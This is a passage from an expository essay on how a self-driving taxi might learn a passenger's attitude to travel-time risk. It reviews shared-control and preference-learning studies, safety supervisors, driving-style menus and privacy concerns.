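Each passenger shows a different pattern of choices across the two tests, but real passengers make errors, so one test of each kind isn't enough to tell them apart. With λ = 1, a passenger who had been doubling the variances takes the risky road 88 percent of the time once she sees the true figures, compared with 27 percent for one whose θ is 0.02. If both explanations start out equally likely, one choice of the risky road raises the probability of a mistaken belief to 0.77, and three in a row raise it to 0.97.

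People who are shown a probability may not believe it or weigh it at face value. In the yellow-light study, most participants still stopped when they were told that the light would turn red only 5 percent of the time. They may have mistakenly disbelieved the figure, or they may have believed it and given it extra weight, as prospect theory predicts, without being mistaken about the road.

The car can test the belief by asking the passenger a direct question, without relying on a choice. Few passengers could estimate a variance, but many could say how long the risky road takes on a bad day. In the simplest distribution, the true answer is 50 minutes. A passenger who thinks the variance is 800 instead of 400 would say about 58, and for the steady road she would say about 49 instead of 45. The car could use her answers to calculate her scores and then infer θ from her choices. Her answers will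 be rough, and squaring their distance from the mean magnifies the errors, so the car should treat them as evidence, not exact values.

### Serving the choice or correcting the belief

Suppose the car finds that its passenger probably has θ = 0.01 and chooses the steady road only because she overestimates how much travel times vary. The car could keep taking the steady road, or it could take the risky one, which is better for her given her θ and how much travel times actually vary.

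The case for correcting her is that she wants a good trip, and her belief about the road is only a means to that. Unlike a dislike of uncertainty, a belief can be factually wrong. Under the true variances, the steady road scores 36 for her and the risky one 34, so a car that follows her choice leaves her worse off by the equivalent of two minutes on every trip. She would presumably choose differently if she knew the true variances, and we would expect a human driver who knew them to tell her.

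One reason to follow her choice is that the car can't be sure whether it reflects a mistaken belief or a real dislike of variance. If her θ is 0.02, the risky road scores 38 and the steady one 37, so taking the risky road makes her worse off by one minute. On the scores alone, the car should take the risky road if the probability of a mistaken belief is above 1/3. But people mind being overruled, and if that is as bad as one extra minute, the threshold rises to 2/3. If it is as bad as two, overruling her is never worthwhile. She may also have information the car lacks, such as a school event that will block the road at four o'clock. Her objection won't help the car decide, because a passenger with a mistaken belief would object as much as one with a real dislike of variance.

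Evidence about trust also favours restraint. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people worked with a human or robotic partner that led them into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired trust in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting a choice repaired only trust in its ability. A taxi that overruled its passenger and got stuck in a jam could truthfully give only the second kind of explanation.

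A third option is to show her the figures and then do what she chooses. If reading them takes 12 seconds, and she believes the figures, this is worthwhile whenever the probability of a mistaken belief is above 1 in 10. It also leaves the decision with her. This seems the best policy for most trips, but prospect theory suggests that her choice may depend on how the figures are presented. A passenger who would gamble when the app describes the outcomes as minutes late might take the certain road when it measures them from a later promised arrival time. The car has to choose a reference point for the display, and that choice could determine which road she takes even if every figure is accurate.

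It is also unclear whether overweighting a small probability is a mistake. A passenger who knows that a long delay has a 5 percent chance may act as if it had an 11 percent chance because she would worry about it for the whole trip, and that worry makes the trip worse for her even if the delay never happens. The car could also treat the difference as an error of reasoning.

Kwon and colleagues use prospect theory to predict people, and stress that this differs from making the robot itself cautious. *Deep CPT-RL* instead trains a simulated robot to maximise prospect-theory values as its own goal. The robot was slightly slower but had fewer bad outcomes, which its designers count as a benefit of human-like caution. A taxi could reasonably use the theory to predict when its passenger will object without adopting her probability weights, but it would then sometimes choose roads it predicts she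 will dislike.

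## Shared control: what the passenger can do and what the car may change

Overriding a self-driving car at a fork is only one way a passenger can influence it. What the car can learn about θ depends on which signals the passenger can send.

| Input | What the person does | What it can show about θ | Possible without a steering wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering together | Turns the wheel or presses a pedal while the system also drives | Very little, though a lot about speed and distance from other cars | No |
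| Taking over | Drives the car herself for a while | Little, unless she reaches a fork | No |
| Choosing a route | Picks from a list of roads | Which side of a switching point θ is on | Yes |
| Stopping the ride | Asks the car to pull over | Very little | Yes |
| Speaking | Describes what she wants, or mentions a deadline | Potentially the most, if the software understands her | Yes |
| Driving-style menu | Picks a label such as "calm" | Depends on what the label controls | Yes |

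A robotaxi without a steering wheel can't collect the two richest streams of data about its rider, but these provide little evidence of her attitude to variable travel times. Her choice of route is the most direct evidence, because she has to weigh each road's average travel time against its variability. A request to stop is hard to interpret, since she may be frightened or carsick, or may have just seen a friend.

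Speech can supply facts that would take many overrides to infer, such as the time of a flight. Luo and colleagues trained their language model on descriptions of this kind. Some driving styles had too few descriptions, so they had GPT-4o write a variant of each real one, changing one to three details to fit a different style. In tests on real descriptions only, 85 percent of the model's choices matched the driving style that participants had approved, compared with 81 percent for a version that did not infer the passenger's state. The participants were describing trips in questionnaires and interviews, so it is unclear how well the model would work on what people say during a ride.

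### Related models and what they hide

Several models deal with the inputs that need a wheel or a joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) studies people guiding a robot arm. *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving* (Zhao and Zhu, 2024) models a driver and an assistance system that control a car together. Two more papers concern takeovers, in which a person takes control back from an automated car. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines what drivers decide, and *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how they drive in the first few seconds.

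| Model | Hidden | Observed | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capponi and colleagues | θ | Overrides and silences | The car's measure of the passengers' risk scores |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | The person's current goal and willingness to adapt | Joystick movements | Points for the object reached, minus a penalty for disagreement |
| Zhao and Zhu | The driver's utility function, which depends on her type | The driver's actions | The driver's estimated utility |
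| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the car's suggestion is right | The suggestion, its stated accuracy and the driver's choice | The driver's expected gain |
| Sun and colleagues | The driver's errors in judging distance, aversion to fast-approaching objects, and delay | The car's recent movements | A simulated driver's reward for safe progress |

#### Willingness to adapt

In the robot-arm experiment, people had to clear two bottles from a table. Each participant said which bottle she wanted to take first, and the experimenters then made the other one worth slightly more to the robot, 11 points instead of 10. In the model, if the robot heads for the other bottle, she switches to the robot's goal with probability α and otherwise keeps her own. The robot updates a joint belief about α and her current goal after each joystick movement.

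Only the robot moves the arm, so a robot that maximised points alone would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the person's. The better bottle's extra point offsets about three such steps, so the robot can briefly head for that bottle to see whether the person gives way, and yield if they don't.

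Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, nine took the better bottle in their last trial, although all had initially preferred the other. Only two of the 17 people with a purely obedient robot ever changed goals. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than one that always went for the better bottle. Trust in the adaptive and obedient robots did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

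A passenger who stays silent may be adapting to the car rather than agreeing with its choice. Suppose the car defaults to the risky road and the passenger is equally likely to be bold or cautious. In the ideal model, every cautious passenger overrides, so silence proves that she is bold. If half of cautious passengers go along with the car, silence raises the probability that she is bold only to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25), or 0.67. A car that ignored this possibility would keep taking compliant, cautious passengers down the risky road, which they dislike.

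A taxi also has less reason to insist than the robot did. The robot knew which bottle was better, but the better road depends on the θ that the car is trying to learn. The car may also learn too late how its passenger reacts. In simulations with people who never adapt, the robot sometimes reached the better bottle because it was already close when it recognised that they were stubborn. A taxi that tests its passenger's reaction near a junction could likewise miss the turn.

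#### Five types of driver

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. In Zhao and Zhu's model, the assistance system leads and the driver follows, choosing her actions according to the noisy-choice model. The system acts at every step, but the driver acts at only two of the five steps in each planning window, because people can't plan as fast as computers. The other three steps therefore provide no information about her.

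The system first uses data from drivers of all five types to learn one utility function that it can quickly adjust to any of them. This is called meta-learning. The system then adapts the function to one driver in 20 rounds, each using ten samples of her driving.

The simulated task was to pass some obstacles on a short three-lane road and stop at a target. Drivers of all five types succeeded with the adapted functions. One of the careful drivers got stuck driving alone, and failed again when the system helped her with the unadapted function. Planning for the average passenger loses a minute on average in the two-route example with equal priors, but here it meant the car never arrived.

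This system adapts before the trip and then treats its estimate as correct, so it never chooses an action to learn more about the driver. All the drivers were simulated, and they chose as the model assumes apart from a few deliberate errors. Zhao and Zhu also exclude drivers who simply follow the system's recommendations, because the system would then be driving alone. A taxi passenger is normally in much the same position as those excluded drivers.

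#### Deciding whether to trust a suggestion

Zhang and colleagues asked 315 people to rate the gain or loss from following or rejecting a car's correct suggestion, on a scale from −10 to 10. For a possible collision, the average ratings were 5.57 for taking evasive action when it was needed, −3.96 for failing to take it, 0.25 for taking it needlessly and 2.77 for carrying on when it wasn't needed.

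These ratings imply how reliable the car must be before a driver should follow its advice. Suppose it advises her to carry on and is right 60 percent of the time. Following the advice has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2.77 − 0.4 × 3.96 = 0.08, while avoiding has 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 5.57 = 2.38, so she should ignore the advice. At 90 percent accuracy, the gains are 2.10 and 0.78, so she should follow it. The threshold is about 79 percent. For a choice between a longer and a shorter route, the same calculation gives a threshold of 56 percent.

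When 54 people made such choices in a desktop simulator with plenty of time, their gains were 15 percent below the best possible. For another 54 people, the shortfall was 24 percent with 2.5 seconds to decide and 49 percent with half a second. Some of the shortfall may reflect personal taste, since the calculation used average ratings from the earlier group. But hurried people also chose the conservative option more often when overtaking or selecting a route. A taxi that offers a new route just before a fork could therefore overestimate the passenger's θ, so it should ask well in advance.

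#### The first seconds after a takeover

Sun and colleagues model the driver with a POMDP. Their simulated driver sees the distances to other cars with some error, dislikes objects that approach quickly, and acts after a delay. The car observes half a second of real driving, searches for the parameter values that best reproduce it in simulation, and then simulates the next three seconds. The parameters can drift during a takeover, as the type does in a model that allows θ to change.

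The data came from 41 people who each took over driving 32 times in a full-scale simulator, with roadworks ahead. The model gave at least one second's warning in 81 percent of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, compared with 12 percent for a version without the human limitations and 20 percent for one that assumed constant speed and direction. Because the test included only collisions, it doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm.

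The inferred errors in judging distance also tended to rise when drivers' eye movements were unusual. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any overlap in time between the two counted as a match, and about a third of moments were classed as unusual based on the spread of gaze alone.

The aversion to approaching objects is a personal attitude to risk, like θ, but it concerns crashing instead of arriving late.

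### A controller that learns from emotions

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, from October 2026, is closer to the taxi because its user is a passenger who never touches the controls. It drives a simulated car on a three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. Every quarter of a second, it plans the next ten seconds so as to minimise the sum over time of

0.5 · (w₁ · slowness + w₂ · sickness + w₃ · acceleration) + 0.5 · collision risk

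The acceleration term also covers braking and cornering. The passenger's three weights add up to one and start equal. The collision term is positive whenever the car is on course to hit another vehicle within five seconds.

The system learns by comparing pairs of one-minute rides. It assumes that the passenger prefers the ride with the higher average emotion score, and predicts her preference by applying the noisy-choice model to each ride's weighted sum of slowness, sickness and acceleration. It picks pairs whose result is hard to predict, updates its belief about the weights by Bayes' rule, and drives using the average weights under that belief. It repeats these steps after every eight rides, so the 256 learning rides in each scenario give 32 updates.

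The emotion scores came from formulas for three simulated passengers. Alice's score depends only on speed. Bob's rises with speed and falls with acceleration and motion sickness. Zoey's rises with speed until her sickness reaches 1 on a ten-point scale, when her score drops from at most 1 to −1,000 or below. Each passenger was simulated with low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, which makes nine scenarios. The table compares the initial and final weights on the same four test rides per scenario.

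| Passenger | Susceptibility | Final weights: speed / sickness / acceleration | Mean emotion before | Mean emotion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Low | 0.87 / 0.10 / 0.04 | 17.34 | 18.82 |
| Alice | Medium | 0.98 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 19.82 | 20.07 |
| Alice | High | 0.97 / 0.00 / 0.02 | 17.94 | 19.84 |
| Bob | Low | 0.14 / 0.81 / 0.06 | 15.43 | 15.49 |
| Bob | Medium | 0.20 / 0.65 / 0.15 | 15.85 | 15.10 |
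| Bob | High | 0.55 / 0.03 / 0.42 | 13.78 | 14.09 |
| Zoey | Low | 0.87 / 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | Medium | 0.82 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Zoey | High | 0.61 / 0.06 / 0.33 | 0.75 | −33.25 |

The mean score rose in seven of the nine scenarios, though sometimes only because of one good ride. For Alice with low or medium susceptibility, three of the four test rides did not improve. The conditions also favoured the controller, which had each passenger's correct susceptibility and error-free readings of her emotions.

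Zoey's score fell from 0.746 to −33.25 because of a single ride, which averaged −135. During that ride her sickness stayed at or above 1 for 7.75 seconds and peaked at 1.079. The sickness penalty rises steeply just below 1, but its weight for Zoey was only 0.06, and a weighted sum always allows some sickness in exchange for enough speed. A firm limit on predicted sickness would suit her better. A passenger with a flight to catch could need a similar limit on the chance of arriving late.

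Bob's example shows why learned weights should not be read as facts about a person. His formula gives sickness the same importance at every level of susceptibility, but the learned weight on it falls from 0.81 to 0.03. Hard acceleration also makes people sick, so different weights can explain the same comparisons. The researchers repeated the experiment, removing one of the passenger's three terms at a time. Leaving out sickness gave the best score in four scenarios, leaving out acceleration did so in another four, and the full method was best in only one. Such ambiguous weights may work on a straight highway but fail on a winding road, where acceleration and sickness are related differently.

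### Which risks are the passenger's to take

A passenger's risk-aversion coefficient θ should determine how much her arrival time may vary, but not how close the car may come to hitting somebody. If she gambles on the faster road and loses, she is the one who arrives late, but when her car follows another too closely, the people in that car share the danger without having agreed to it. The two kinds of risk can't always be separated, since the faster road might run past a school.

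Some systems mix the two kinds of risk. Luo and colleagues' planner summarises a passenger's urgency, condition, preferences and risk tolerance as one of three driving styles: aggressive, standard or conservative. This label influences both the route and the car's movements. A passenger who is relaxed about when she arrives could therefore be driven more aggressively, within the planner's usual safety constraints. Separate settings for the two kinds of risk would avoid this.

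#### Fixed weights

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* fixes the weight on collision risk at 0.5 and lets the passenger's preferences divide the other half. Speed starts with a third of that half, about 0.17, so collision risk has three times the weight of speed. For Alice, the weight on speed rises to as much as 0.49, almost equal to the weight on collision risk.

In the final test rides, Alice with high susceptibility was on average 1.6 seconds from a collision at the closest moment of each ride, assuming speeds stayed the same, compared with 3.8 to 4.5 seconds for Bob. A fixed weight determines how much each unit of collision risk counts in the car's decisions, but it doesn't limit the total risk, so the car still takes more risk for a passenger who gains more from speed.

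#### Supervisors

The same controller has a separate safety supervisor, which checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan. If it predicts a collision or a departure from the road, it replaces the plan with a command from a fixed list. The supervisor intervened on 1.6 percent of steps during learning. In the final tests, it intervened most often for Alice with high susceptibility (4.3 percent) and least often for Bob with high susceptibility (0.6 percent), so it was partly compensating for the passenger's preference for speed.

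The full method had no collisions in 3,492 rides, but those rides total only about 58 hours of driving. Even if all the rides were independent, the true rate could still be one collision in about 1,200 rides. The version without the acceleration term had one collision during learning.

The safety measures also failed in ways that a collision count doesn't show. On 49 steps, the supervisor found no safe command in its list and chose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest. The car exceeded its own limits on movement on 106 steps, 90 of them when the planner's calculation failed and a simple backup took over. Sideways acceleration had a limit of 2.2 metres per second squared but reached 11.7, which would push a passenger sideways with a force greater than her weight.

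#### Personalisation only when risk is low

*RESPOND* applies a driver's style only when risk is low. It divides the car's surroundings into a grid of 15 cells and grades the risk in each from 0 to 3. When risk is high, it looks for a stored scene with the same grid and repeats an action that worked there. When risk is low, it matches smaller parts of the grid instead.

In 53 recorded cases of another vehicle cutting in dangerously, its decisions led to lower risk than the human driver's in 85 percent, or all but eight. The grid has more than a billion possible patterns, so an exact match may not exist. A style can also be harmless at each moment and still lead towards danger. For example, a sporty style might close the gap to the car in front while the measured risk is low, leaving less room for the cautious rules to work when that car brakes.

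The simplest protection for a taxi is to use θ to choose the route and to drive every route in the same way. The 2017 model fits this well because its actions are directions at junctions and stops. The company would still have to exclude routes that are unsafe for other people.

### Menus, inference and privacy

Some cars on sale already let the driver choose a driving style. Tesla's driver-assistance software has offered profiles called Chill, Standard and Hurry. In 2022, after talks with the US road-safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a feature that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. A driver may want to save the time a full stop takes, but the stop sign also protects other people.

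A menu has advantages over inference. It works on the first ride, the passenger knows what she has chosen, and the company needs to store only one setting. But she can't tell from a label such as "Hurry" whether the car will take a less predictable road or just follow the vehicle in front more closely. She may also forget to change the setting before a trip to the airport.

A better menu for the two-route example would describe the routes themselves, as "usually 10 or 50 minutes" and "usually 25 or 45 minutes". The menu would cover only the risk that is the passenger's to take, and she wouldn't have to decide what type of person she is. But choosing would take her time on every trip, and the information is often worth less than half a minute.

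The car can also combine the two methods by treating a saved menu setting as evidence. Suppose 90 percent of cautious passengers and 20 percent of bold ones choose "predictable". If the two types are equally likely beforehand, that choice raises the probability that the passenger is cautious from 0.50 to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or about 0.82. Later overrides can correct this estimate if she misunderstood the label or her attitude has changed.

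The methods differ greatly in how much personal data they need. With two candidate types, the taxi's belief is a single number, which the passenger's phone could store. Sun and colleagues' model needs only the car's movements to make its estimates, though they used eye tracking to check it. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* assumes a continuous reading of the passenger's emotions, where she is looking, and how easily she gets sick. Luo and colleagues collected records that include emotional and physical states, trust, attention and personal attributes. Some of this is probably health data, which European Union law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data.

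Even the single number is sensitive, because θ shows what the passenger would pay to avoid uncertainty. The steady road is worth ten minutes to a passenger with θ = 0.05. If she values a minute at 50 cents, a company that knows this could charge her up to $5 extra for the steady road, while a bold passenger would pay nothing extra. An insurer might also want the number, but would probably often misjudge people with it, because their choices in different domains are only weakly correlated.

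Deleting the belief after every ride would prevent both uses, but the car would then start each of a daily commuter's rides with the same belief it uses for a stranger.
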